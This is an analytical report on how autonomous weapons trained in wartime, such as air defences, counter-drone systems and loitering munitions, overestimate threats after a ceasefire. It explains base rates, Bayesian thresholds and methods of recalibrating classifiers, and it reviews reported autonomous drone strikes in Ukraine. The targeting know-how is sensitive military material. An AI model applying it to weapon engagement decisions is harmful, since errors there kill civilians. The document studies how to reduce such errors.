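# Recalibrating autonomous systems trained in conflict for ceasefires and peacekeeping

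## What changes for an autonomous system when fighting stops

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Armies design these weapons for war, tune them during it and increasingly train them on recordings of it. A ceasefire suddenly changes the traffic around them. Recalibration means changing their scores and settings so they are correct for the new conditions.

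Suppose an air-defence battery stands beside a city under bombardment. Its crew treats nearly every unknown object on the radar as an attacker and is nearly always right, because airliners have stopped flying and friendly pilots keep to agreed corridors. Then a ceasefire begins, but the battery's radar, software and settings stay the same. Within days, airliners are back overhead and aid flights are asking for unusual routes. Monitors launch small drones to check that both armies keep the truce, and some of these drones are the same model the enemy used for spotting. On the ground, families drive back to houses near the old front line.

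When fighting stops, the base rate, meaning the share of all observed objects that are hostile, falls sharply. Any given alarm is then far more likely to be false, even if the sensor works exactly as well as before. False alarms, in which the system classes a harmless object as hostile, can also do more harm. Under bombardment they usually wasted a missile, but during a ceasefire one can kill a planeload of passengers or restart the war. Misses, in which the system classes a hostile object as harmless, remain dangerous because truces can fail and a battery that has stood down is an attractive target.

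### From sensor to shot

A radar, camera, microphone or radio receiver picks up signals. Software groups detections that seem to come from the same object into a track, which records the object's position, speed, height and heading. The threat classifier then scores how likely the track is to be hostile. If the score passes the decision threshold, the system warns its crew, recommends an attack or fires. The last step is engagement, which may be a missile, a burst of gunfire, a jamming signal or a drone that rams the target.

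Suppose an air-defence battery is tracking a slow aircraft that is heading for a power station at 300 metres and does not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query. IFF is a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. During the fighting, when almost no civilian aircraft were flying, a crew could reasonably treat silence as a sign of an enemy. After the truce, the silent aircraft may be an air ambulance with a faulty IFF set or a ceasefire monitor's quadcopter that never carried one.

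Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, govern the whole chain. They may allow fire at anything unidentified inside a closed zone, or only at something that has itself attacked.

A high expectation of threat can therefore sit in several parts of one system. Engineers may have written it into the classifier, or the classifier may have learned it from examples in which almost everything was a target. The crew may have lowered the threshold after a bad night. Commanders may have closed a block of airspace to all aircraft. New orders on the day of the truce address only the closed airspace, so someone has to look for the other sources.

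Autonomous systems involve people at different points in an attack. In some systems, an operator approves every attack. A defence system in automatic mode engages by itself unless an operator stops it, which suits incoming missiles that leave only seconds to decide. Some weapons have no link to an operator after launch. Much of the AI in drones over Ukraine is limited to what Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, calls the "last mile", in which software steers the final approach to a target picked by a remote pilot. One Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that without such help the crew could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*, 2025).

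Governments disagree about how much human involvement is enough. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgement", while France wants a human kept in the decision loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). Putting a person at the last step does not guarantee a second opinion. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, argued in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This is a problem in a ceasefire, because the operator may be the only one in the chain who knows about it.

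### Which systems learn

Long-range air defence systems have traditionally used rules written by people to classify what they detect, comparing its speed, height, path and IFF reply with stored profiles. The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 worked this way, so the problem is older than machine learning, and it is older than computers too. An anti-personnel mine is autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it", as Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations put it in an AFP article republished by Al-Monitor. Because the mine responds only to weight, it can still explode after the war when a farmer steps on it.

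Counter-drone systems, which detect, identify and disable drones by jamming, laser, gun or interceptor, combine written rules with trained image recognition. UNITED24 Media reports that interceptor drones now account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills, with success rates of up to 95% when AI assists. One planned battery of 64 interceptors needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Sentry guns are also becoming more automated. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to track targets, the BBC reported in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*.

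Loitering munitions, drones that fly out to find a target and crash into it, vary widely in how much of the targeting they automate. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes two Russian designs at opposite ends of this range. On the cheap Molniya, an operator locks onto an object and the onboard vision software tracks it by contrast and movement. The software does not identify the object or judge whether it is hostile, so the operator must do both. The V2U uses a trained neural network (YOLOv5, a widely used object detector) to search for vehicles, infrastructure and people and select among them. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025 alone, so the simpler kind of AI is the one in mass use.

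Targeting software proposes targets for people or other machines to act on. Ukraine's DELTA system, for example, uses neural networks to identify ground and aerial targets automatically. General-purpose language models are also used this way. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that US forces relied on Anthropic's Claude for operations in Iran in early 2026.

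A ceasefire affects autonomous systems differently depending on whether they stay in use. A one-way attack drone does nothing until somebody launches it, and a truce forbids the launch. Air defences, counter-drone systems and sentry guns stay switched on because the truce may not hold, so these are the systems in which an outdated expectation of threat would cause harm.

### War as training data

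Ukraine has the best-documented pipeline from battlefield data to trained classifiers. In March 2026, it opened its battlefield data to companies and allied governments, which can train models through a controlled platform without direct access to the sensitive databases. The data include millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, and DELTA's recognition networks have already been trained on them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that allies want the data because models need it to recognise how people and machines look and behave on a battlefield. A Euromaidan Press headline gives the scale as *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

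The content of the videos matters more here than their volume. According to UNITED24 Media, they show attacks on soldiers and vehicles and people's attempts to evade them, such as a soldier jumping or a driver swerving to avoid a drone. People who run from drones in this footage are usually combatants, but civilians who have lived through the same war will also run from drones, including those flown by monitors. It is unknown whether any trained model treats running as a sign of a target. The ministry's announcement does not break down the frames by content, so outsiders cannot tell how many show civilians or empty roads.

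A country at peace already has access to some of this data. On 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to the Avengers AI Labs database, which collects images of tanks, infantry, aircraft and drones from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* says that the first trial, at a British defence site, will combine Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cable that acts as a sensor. The stated aim is to protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". Data from a battlefield will therefore be used at a perimeter fence where most passers-by are presumably harmless, although the system is a sensor, not a weapon, and the announcement does not explain what the Ukrainian data contribute.

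Russia has built tools to retrain models faster. According to CSIS, Mushtra-E, from the drone maker Kronshtadt, automates the retraining of recognition networks in the field, from taking in new imagery to redeploying the model, and accepts only trusted data from the user's own aircraft. In wartime, this process would keep a model up to date with the current battle. After a truce, it could also adapt the model to peacetime conditions, provided that someone keeps flying the aircraft, labels the harmless traffic and installs the retrained model.

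Some weapons that use machine learning are trained in simulation rather than on combat footage. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 had trained "in virtual reality to track specific objects". For such a weapon, the designers' choice of objects matters more than the mix of traffic in any recording.

### Attacks without a human decision

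By late 2026, three sets of reports had described drones selecting and attacking targets in Ukraine with no human involved in the final decision. The evidence for these reports is uneven.

The earliest case is a Ukrainian test in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, described in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ten quadcopters cut their communications, searched an area and struck what they found. Later inspections by human-piloted drones showed that the swarm had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. The only source is the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed". Kyiv has not confirmed his account, and the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation. If his account is right, the crew's choice of area in effect set the base rate at 100% for everything the drones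 could recognise there.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U drone. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, so an operator could not steer them. CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and attacked. This is the most worrying case for a ceasefire, because vehicles and civilians gather on roads again when fighting stops. But V2Us from June and July 2025 still carried modems, so an operator may have had some part in the May attack.

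The third case has the most physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's summary of the *New York Times* investigation (2026), Ukrainian experts think it flew without a remote pilot because the drones in its group of about six had no antennas and transmitted nothing, and investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage. The fatal drone's module was not encrypted, so they could also read its terrain images and its code, which showed the kinds of object it had learned to attack, including propane tanks. Operators had chosen the petrol station but left the drone to choose the exact object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that they "selected a target category, not a victim". The findings are those of Ukrainian officials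 and experts, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones.

Fortune (2026) reported that the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons when they renewed their call for restrictions in August 2026. In Crimea, Ukraine was meanwhile testing AI that selects targets independently, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov.

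Both sides have a strong reason to keep using autonomous navigation. It raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. However, Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point, and a radius that is reasonable in an evacuated village can be too large once the residents return.

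### Ceasefire, buffer zone, peacekeeping mission

In a ceasefire, the warring parties agree to stop attacking one another, but their armies usually stay in place, armed, and keep the right to defend themselves. An enemy tank that was a target during the fighting simply for being an enemy tank is now one only if it attacks or is about to. A recognition network that labels it "enemy tank" is still correct, but a system that recommends firing because of that label is now wrong. Better probabilities alone cannot fix this, because the definition of a target now depends on what the tank does, not only on its identity.

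A monitored buffer zone is a strip from which both sides withdraw troops or heavy weapons while observers watch it. Neither army may enter. Observers record and protest any intrusion as a violation, but an intrusion does not by itself permit anyone to shoot. The observers are often unarmed, and those who carry weapons do so mainly to protect themselves.

A peacekeeping mission brings in outside troops, normally with the consent of the main parties. United Nations peacekeepers may use force in self-defence and in defence of their mandate, which often includes protecting civilians. They have no standing enemy, and a militia that lets a convoy through may attack a village a few days later, so no type of vehicle or uniform counts as hostile in itself.

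*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (a report by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues from the UN's disarmament research institute) groups peace operations with disaster relief and search and rescue, separately from armed conflict. It places border security under support to national security. The report also says that the same type of operation can fall inside or outside armed conflict, depending on how violent it becomes, which matters for anyone hoping to give a weapon a "peace" setting.

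### The claim under examination

The claim is that systems shaped by war overestimate the likelihood of threats in peacetime, because signing a ceasefire does not change their software. An alert threshold that suited a sky full of attackers will produce mostly false alarms when nearly all the aircraft are airliners.

There are reasons to doubt that systems trained in conflict will overreact after a ceasefire. Weapons like the Molniya do not estimate threat, so they cannot overestimate it. Crews and commanders can tighten their orders within hours, and a cautious operator may compensate for a classifier that flags too many threats. Training on war footage can also cause errors in both directions, since a network trained only on front-line traffic might miss an unfamiliar threat as easily as it mistakes an unfamiliar ambulance for one.

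Arthur Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns*, written for the same UN institute, that conditions in the field always vary more than the data engineers use to build and verify a system. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example from a 2020 sales demonstration, in which a targeting algorithm meant to tell military from civilian vehicles marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. That warning about data concerns the move from the laboratory to the battlefield. The move from the battlefield to a truce is the same kind of change, but the example doesn't show how large that change is.

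None of the evidence on the systems described here comes from a direct test, which would count the false alarms and misses of a deployed weapon with a learned classifier before and after a truce, with its software unchanged. The accounts of the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drones rest on wreckage, recovered code and field observation, which can show how a weapon works but not how often it errs. The Ukrainian ministry's announcement about its data gives no error rates. The war that produced these systems has also not yet had a lasting ceasefire in which to measure them. Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* that officials were still preparing for peace talks with Russia as of 4 December 2026. For now the claim is an inference from statistics, older automated weapons and the behaviour of human operators.

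## What a fall in the threat rate does to a classifier

The claim that wartime systems overreact in a truce rests first on a rule of probability that applies to any detector. The rule uses three numbers: how often the detector alarms at a hostile object, how often it alarms at a harmless one, and the base rate, which is the share of objects that are hostile. A ceasefire can change the base rate without changing the other two numbers.

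### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one.

Write H for "the track is hostile", N for "the track is harmless" and E for the evidence, such as an alarm. There are two ways to work out what share of all tracks are hostile and also set off the alarm. One can take the share of tracks that are hostile and multiply it by the share of those that set off the alarm. Or one can take the share of tracks that set off the alarm and multiply it by the share of those that are hostile. The answer must be the same:

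P(H) × P(E|H) = P(E) × P(H|E)

The vertical bar means "given". The same equation holds for harmless tracks, with N in place of H. Dividing the hostile equation by the harmless one cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H|E) / P(N|E) = [P(H) / P(N)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|N)]

or, in words, **posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**.

The prior odds are the odds that a track is hostile before anyone has examined it. They come from the base rate, which statisticians call the prior, and depend on who is flying that week. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the track is hostile than if it is harmless, and it depends on the sensor and its software. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

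### The same alarm in war and in a truce

A hypothetical classifier catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95. During the war, one track in five is hostile, so the prior odds are 0.25 and the posterior odds after an alarm are 0.25 × 95 = 23.75. A crew that treats every alarm as an attack will therefore be right about 96% of the time.

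After the ceasefire, one track in 4,000 is hostile. The prior odds are 1 to 3,999, the posterior odds after an alarm are about 0.024, and about 2.3% of alarms are correct. Equivalently, among 4,000 tracks, the classifier will probably catch the one attacker but will also flag 1% of the other 3,999, which is about 40 false alarms for each real threat. A base rate this low is plausible even in wartime. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio" for the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003.

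When the threat rate falls, a track that sets off no alarm is less likely to be hostile. About one in 80 such tracks is hostile during the war, compared with about one in 79,000 after it.

To keep 96% of alarms correct after the prior odds have fallen about a thousandfold, a classifier's likelihood ratio would have to rise by the same factor. With the same catch rate, false alarms would have to drop from one harmless track in 100 to one in 100,000. Computer security has the same problem, because intrusions are rare among network events. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson warned that a detector of rare intrusions needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high catch rate. Erbacher (2022) revisited that warning in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, and found that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms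 at a rate of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. Those rates are for network traffic and are little guide to rates for aircraft, but they show that computer security had still not solved the problem two decades after Axelsson's warning.

Drone-detection research seldom reaches false-alarm rates this low either. *EchoHawk* (2026) reports how many drones its acoustic detector catches at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because counter-drone systems in service "tolerate few false alarms". But if one object in 4,000 is hostile, only 2.4% of alarms at the 1% setting would be correct, even if the detector caught every drone.

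The invented classifier's overall accuracy rises from about 98.2% in the war to 99.0% after the truce, even though nearly all its alarms are then false. A classifier that never sounded an alarm would be more accurate still, at 99.975%. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in a US Navy journal, criticise a general who set a gunner's "90 percent success rate on flash cards" as the mark for target-recognition software to beat. They object that such software breaks down on images unlike those in the test. The base rate is another reason for doubt, because whoever makes the flash cards chooses what share of them show enemy vehicles. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that in medicine it is generally not meaningful to compare accuracy across samples with different rates of disease.

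### Correcting a wartime score

Many classifiers give each track a score between 0 and 1 that their users read as a probability. If engineers fitted those scores to wartime traffic, each one already has the wartime prior odds multiplied into it. To update a score, divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

**new odds = old odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)**

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the same result for probabilities. If p is the old score, b the old base rate and b′ the new one, the corrected score is

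p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

Applying the formula doesn't require retraining the classifier or examining its internals. As Elkan remarks, it lets a classifier trained on one population be used on another, which relaxes an assumption behind almost all machine learning research.

In the worked example, the prior odds fall from 1/4 to 1/3,999, which is the same as multiplying them by almost exactly 0.001. A wartime score of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, and multiplying those by 0.001 gives odds of about 1 to 1. A track that the display shows as 99.9% likely to be hostile is now about as likely to be harmless as hostile.

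| Wartime score | Chance that the track is hostile after the truce |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 0.96 | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

Almost all the useful differences between tracks are now in scores above 0.99. A display that rounds to whole percentages would show "100%" both for a track that is probably hostile and for one that has an even chance of being hostile.

The correction also needs the original scores to be calibrated, so that nine in ten objects with a score of 90% are hostile. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident, and that engineers need to calibrate them before using their scores this way. The error matters most at the top of the scale. Suppose that tracks with a wartime score of 0.999 were in fact hostile only 99 times in 100. Nobody would notice the difference during the war.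 After the truce, the formula would give such a track a 50% chance of being hostile, but the correct figure would be 9%.

If nobody corrects the scores after the threat rate falls, they add up to more attackers than there are. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) describes how, when the class mix changes, a model will on average overestimate some classes and underestimate others. If the invented classifier gave each track its correct wartime probability, about 96% after an alarm and 1.2% otherwise, its scores for 4,000 ceasefire tracks would add up to about 89 attackers, when there is actually only one.

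### Where to put the threshold

Even a correct probability does not settle whether to fire, because the two possible mistakes cost different amounts. Let F be the cost of firing on a harmless track and M the cost of letting a hostile one through, and count correct decisions as free. If p is the chance that the track is hostile, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the cheaper choice when p / (1 − p) is greater than F / M, which is the same as when p is greater than F / (F + M). Putting Bayes' rule in place of the odds gives the strength of evidence that a shot needs:

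**fire if likelihood ratio > (harmless tracks ÷ hostile tracks) × (F ÷ M)**

A ceasefire changes both terms on the right. If the commander counts a missed attack during the bombardment as four times worse than a wasted missile, the threshold is 4 × ¼ = 1, so the battery should fire at anything that the evidence makes even slightly more likely to be hostile. After the truce, F rises because a wrong shot may restart the war, but M does not fall to zero, because a missed attack still kills. If the commander now counts a wrong shot as ten times worse than a missed attack, the threshold is 3,999 × 10, or about 40,000. The change in the base rate raises the threshold by a factor of about 1,000, and the change in F/M raises it by a factor of 40.

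Commanders will disagree about how bad a miss is compared with shooting down something harmless. A successful attack can also end a truce, and the people the battery protects may reasonably care more about misses than diplomats do. But keeping the wartime setting means firing on the hypothetical classifier's alarm alone. With a likelihood ratio of 95, that is justified only if a miss is more than 42 times as bad as shooting down something harmless.

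The less harm or inconvenience a response causes, the lower its threshold. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, and that people tolerate them because the inconvenience is small. If making a radio call or taking a second look through a camera is a hundredth as bad as missing a threat, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a threat is above about 1%. The old alarm is right 2.3% of the time, so the right response to it is to point a camera at the track rather than fire a missile.

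In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for the US military's missile-defence planners, Ralston (1999) worked through this calculation for air defence. The study combines four sources: IFF, a visual observer, a radar that recognises aircraft types, and a shared data network. Each track gets one of five labels from "friend" to "hostile", and in general only "hostile" leads to engagement. All the performance figures and costs are illustrative. When nine in ten aircraft are friendly, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 81 for a track to be labelled "hostile". Ralston treats the sources as independent, so their likelihood ratios multiply. When all four indicate an enemy, the product is 270, which is enough for the label "hostile".

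Ralston then raises the friendly share to 99%, which he suggests could happen after several days of a successful air campaign. This raises the threshold for engaging to 891. With the same sensors as before, no combination of readings reaches that threshold, so the rule with the lowest expected loss is never to engage.

Long before that point, when 90% of traffic is friendly, the least-cost rule labels only 13% of enemy aircraft "hostile", although another 65% are labelled "unknown-assume enemy" and stay under suspicion. A battery guarding a city through an uncertain truce could hardly accept a permanent "never engage", so it needs more evidence. Ralston adds three independent sources: whether the aircraft follows airspace procedures, where it took off, and whether anyone has seen it do something hostile. At the setting that catches half of all enemy aircraft, these cut the share of friends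 labelled "hostile" from about 1% to about 0.2%. When all seven sources agree, the study's figures multiply to a likelihood ratio of 7,200. That is more than enough when 99% of traffic is friendly, but if only one track in 4,000 were hostile, the required ratio would be about 36,000. Hostile action is by far the strongest evidence of the three additions, and it suits a ceasefire, where conduct also determines what is a lawful target.

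The study also shows that the thresholds depend only on the base rate and the costs, while the ranking of tracks from most to least suspicious depends only on the sensors. A commander could therefore move the threshold on the first day of a truce without changing the radar or retraining anything.

### Training data, settings and crews

That change helps only if people know whether the wartime expectation comes from the class balance of the training data, from hand-set thresholds and rules, or from what operators expect to see.

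Classifiers learn how common each class is as well as what it looks like. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) explains that a larger share of one class in the training data raises the probability the model assigns to that class and moves the boundary so that more cases fall into it. The supply of war footage for training is growing quickly. Ukraine is letting up to 12 British firms train models on 5 million frames of combat (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). More than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war have gone into a dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users (Zavadska, 2026, *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*). Ukraine's defence ministry says models trained on its data already help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to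 train AI*). The base rate a model learns from such footage depends on the mix of labels. Crews fly where they expect to find the enemy, so targets are probably much more common in their recordings than on the same roads in peacetime.

Numbers set by hand can carry the same expectation without any learning. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) notes that vendors or agencies often quietly set the alarm thresholds in police software, although these decide when police action begins. Some military identification software takes the base rate as an explicit input. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018), by the Airbus engineer Bodenmüller, describes a standard method already used in naval and ground-based air defences. The method takes a "Force Mix Ratio", the expected share of each kind of object in the area, and a loss table,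 which sets the penalty for each wrong label. Bodenmüller calls for separate loss tables when the alert state changes, for instance from peace to tension. A ceasefire needs the reverse change and a new Force Mix Ratio. The software can warn its operator when the sensors point strongly to a class that the ratio makes very unlikely. If the ratio is left over from the war, the software won't treat "hostile" as unlikely, so a hostile reading won't trigger the warning.

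Assumptions are harder to see in rules written in words. One of Ralston's examples, which sounds prudent and mentions no base rate, permits fire if either the observer or the recognition radar indicates an enemy, provided that neither IFF nor the data network indicates a friend. This allows a shot when the radar indicates an enemy but the observer reports a friend, IFF gets no reply and the network has no information. On the study's figures, that combination has a likelihood ratio of about 8. The target is then an enemy two times in three if one track in five is hostile, but only about once in 500 if one in 4,000 is.

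Operators bring their own expectations. According to Brookings, US forces sent Patriot batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, and crews relied on the automation accordingly. Showing operators a probability does not remove this effect. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* argues that one soldier will read that figure as a coin toss and another as a near certainty, depending on temperament and experience. The article supports this with argument rather than an experiment, but the risk is plausible, and operators can overestimate or underestimate a threat by counting the same expectation twice. Suppose engineers correct a score of 0.999 to 0.5 after a truce and nobody tells the crew. An operator who knows that attacks have become rare may discount the number again, arrive at about one in a thousand, and ignore a real attack.

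### The objection from balanced training sets

Engineers often deliberately choose the proportion of threats to non-threats in a training set, so a classifier trained on war data does not necessarily learn the wartime threat rate.

Balancing the classes is common in drone detection. *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder for Robust Drone* (2025) started with four types of drone and one non-drone class, all of about equal size, so drones made up some 80% of the examples. It then repeated non-drone examples until the two groups were the same size. *EchoHawk* weighted the classes during training because drones were the minority in its data. *AVID* (2026), a collection of colour and infrared images of birds and drones, comes with an estimate of how separable the two are, which assumes they are equally common. Flores and colleagues note that developers also intentionally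 train many medical scores on groups more balanced than the ones doctors will see.

The objection is correct that the resulting error does not come from the war. But a balanced set has its own base rate of 50%, which is higher than the wartime rate of 20% in the worked example, so balancing makes the overestimate worse. After the truce, a score of 0.999 means a 20% chance of a threat if the classifier learned on balanced data, compared with 50% if it learned on wartime proportions.

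A balanced training set has one advantage: engineers know its base rate exactly and can divide it out. Elkan recommends a balanced set for this purpose when nobody yet knows the base rate in use. But someone still has to supply the rate for the place where the system will serve. If a team does that in the middle of a war, the wartime rate re-enters the system as a setting. The same happens if a crew adjusts the threshold until the alarms seem about right. The error then comes from the setting, not the training data, so retraining on peacetime footage would not help.

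### How far the arithmetic reaches

If a classifier has a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and one track in 4,000 is hostile, then 2.3% of its alarms are right. This result follows from arithmetic, so it is certain in a way that field reports rarely are, but only given its inputs, none of which comes from a weapon in service. The calculation cannot show how often real systems fail or whether a given army has already corrected for the change. Making that correction requires an estimate of the new base rate, which is itself difficult to produce.

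The calculation also assumes label shift, which Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, define as a change in how common each class is while each class looks the same as before. In their example, a disease causes the same symptoms in a pandemic as in an ordinary year, but far more people have it, so a diagnostic model from ordinary times needs correcting. A truce makes threats less common, but it also changes what harmless traffic looks like. Aid flights on unusual routes and monitors' quadcopters were rare or absent when the engineers measured the 1% false-alarm rate. If the classifier flags 3% of the new harmless traffic, there are 120 false alarms for each real threat, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right. If the returning airliners file flight plans and answer IFF, it may flag only 0.1%, which gives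 four false alarms for each threat, and about 19% of alarms are right. Attackers may also start flying like the returning civilian traffic. Heiser and colleagues write that a shift is in general hard to adapt to when the appearance of the classes changes in unknown ways. Multiplying the odds by a new ratio will not correct for it.

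## Methods of recalibration and their limits

An army that wants to remove a wartime expectation of threat from its software has six options. From the smallest change to the largest, it can move the decision threshold, correct the scores for a known base rate, estimate that rate from unlabelled traffic, refit the calibration on newly labelled tracks, retrain the classifier, or replace it. The smaller changes take minutes, but they work only if hostile and harmless tracks still look as they did in the war. Larger changes can avoid that assumption if there are enough labelled examples from the truce, which are hard to collect because very few attackers appear during that period.

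### Moving the threshold or correcting the scores

A crew can move the firing threshold without changing the classifier. In the earlier example, where one truce track in 4,000 was hostile, a shot needed a likelihood ratio of about 40,000, which corresponds to a score of 0.9999 on the wartime scale. The crew can either keep the old scores and raise the threshold to 0.9999, or correct the scores and fire above 91%. Both rules select the same tracks, but uncorrected scores still overstate the threat on the display, and any other software that reads them as probabilities will use the wrong values.

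Someone has to supply the new base rate. Air traffic controllers know roughly how many civil flights cross a sector, and monitors log violations, so an estimate may exist. Even a correct base rate doesn't settle how to change the scores, because many different adjustments match that rate. Tasche (2025) explains this problem in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* for banks that adjust borrowers' default probabilities to a forecast default rate.

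The simplest method is to multiply every score by the same number. In the battery example, the wartime scores of 4,000 truce tracks add up to about 89 attackers when there is only one, so this method divides each score by 89. An alarm then means a 1.1% chance of an attack. The odds correction also gives a total of one attacker, but with it an alarm means a 2.3% chance, and a track with no alarm gets about one-eleventh the probability of being hostile that it gets from simple division. The odds correction is right under label shift, but without label shift both methods may be wrong.

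Tasche notes that banks sometimes use a deliberately inflated default rate because regulators want them to err on the side of caution. Air defence has no equivalent cautious choice, because an inflated threat rate protects the city against a missed attack but puts airliners at greater risk.

### Two ways to estimate the new rate

In the first days of a truce, there may be no reliable threat rate to enter. Counting alarms overestimates the rate when most of them are false. For example, if 4,000 truce tracks set off 41 alarms and nearly all are false, the count gives a threat rate of about 1%, roughly 40 times the true rate. Two standard estimators allow for the classifier's known errors without requiring anyone to label the truce tracks.

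The confusion-matrix method uses only the classifier's final outputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for modern machine learning, although epidemiologists had used a forerunner in the 1960s. It has four steps:

1. Take labelled wartime tracks that the classifier did not train on, and count how often each true class receives each output. The resulting table is the confusion matrix. For 1,000 tracks, the example classifier gives 190 hostile tracks with an alarm, 10 hostile without, 8 harmless with an alarm and 792 harmless without.
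2. Run the unchanged classifier on the truce tracks and record what share receives each output.
3. Solve for the class mix that would produce those shares. If C is the confusion matrix (as shares of all tracks) and μ the list of output shares in the truce, the solution is w = C⁻¹μ, where w gives the ratio of new share to old share for each class.
4. Multiply each ratio by the old share to get the new one.

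With two classes, this reduces to a single line:

**new base rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

For 41 alarms in 4,000 tracks, that is (1.025% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or about one in 3,800, which is close to the truth. The method works even when the classifier's scores are badly calibrated, but it requires label shift, some examples of every class in the wartime data, and a classifier whose outputs differ between the classes.

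The expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure, which Marco Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the full scores:

1. Start with the wartime base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct every truce track's score for the current guess, using the odds formula.
3. Average the corrected scores. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In symbols, if s(i|x) is the wartime score of track x for class i, b(i) the wartime share of that class and π(i) the current guess, step 2 computes

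p(i|x) = [π(i)/b(i)] s(i|x) ÷ Σⱼ [π(j)/b(j)] s(j|x)

and step 3 sets π(i) to the mean of p(i|x) over all the tracks. In the battery example, the wartime rate implies 800 attackers among 4,000 tracks. After one round the guess falls to 89, which is just the sum of the uncorrected scores, then to 33, 20 and 14, and eventually to about one. The procedure also leaves the crew with a corrected score for every track. Like any use of the odds correction, it needs wartime scores that are well calibrated for every class.

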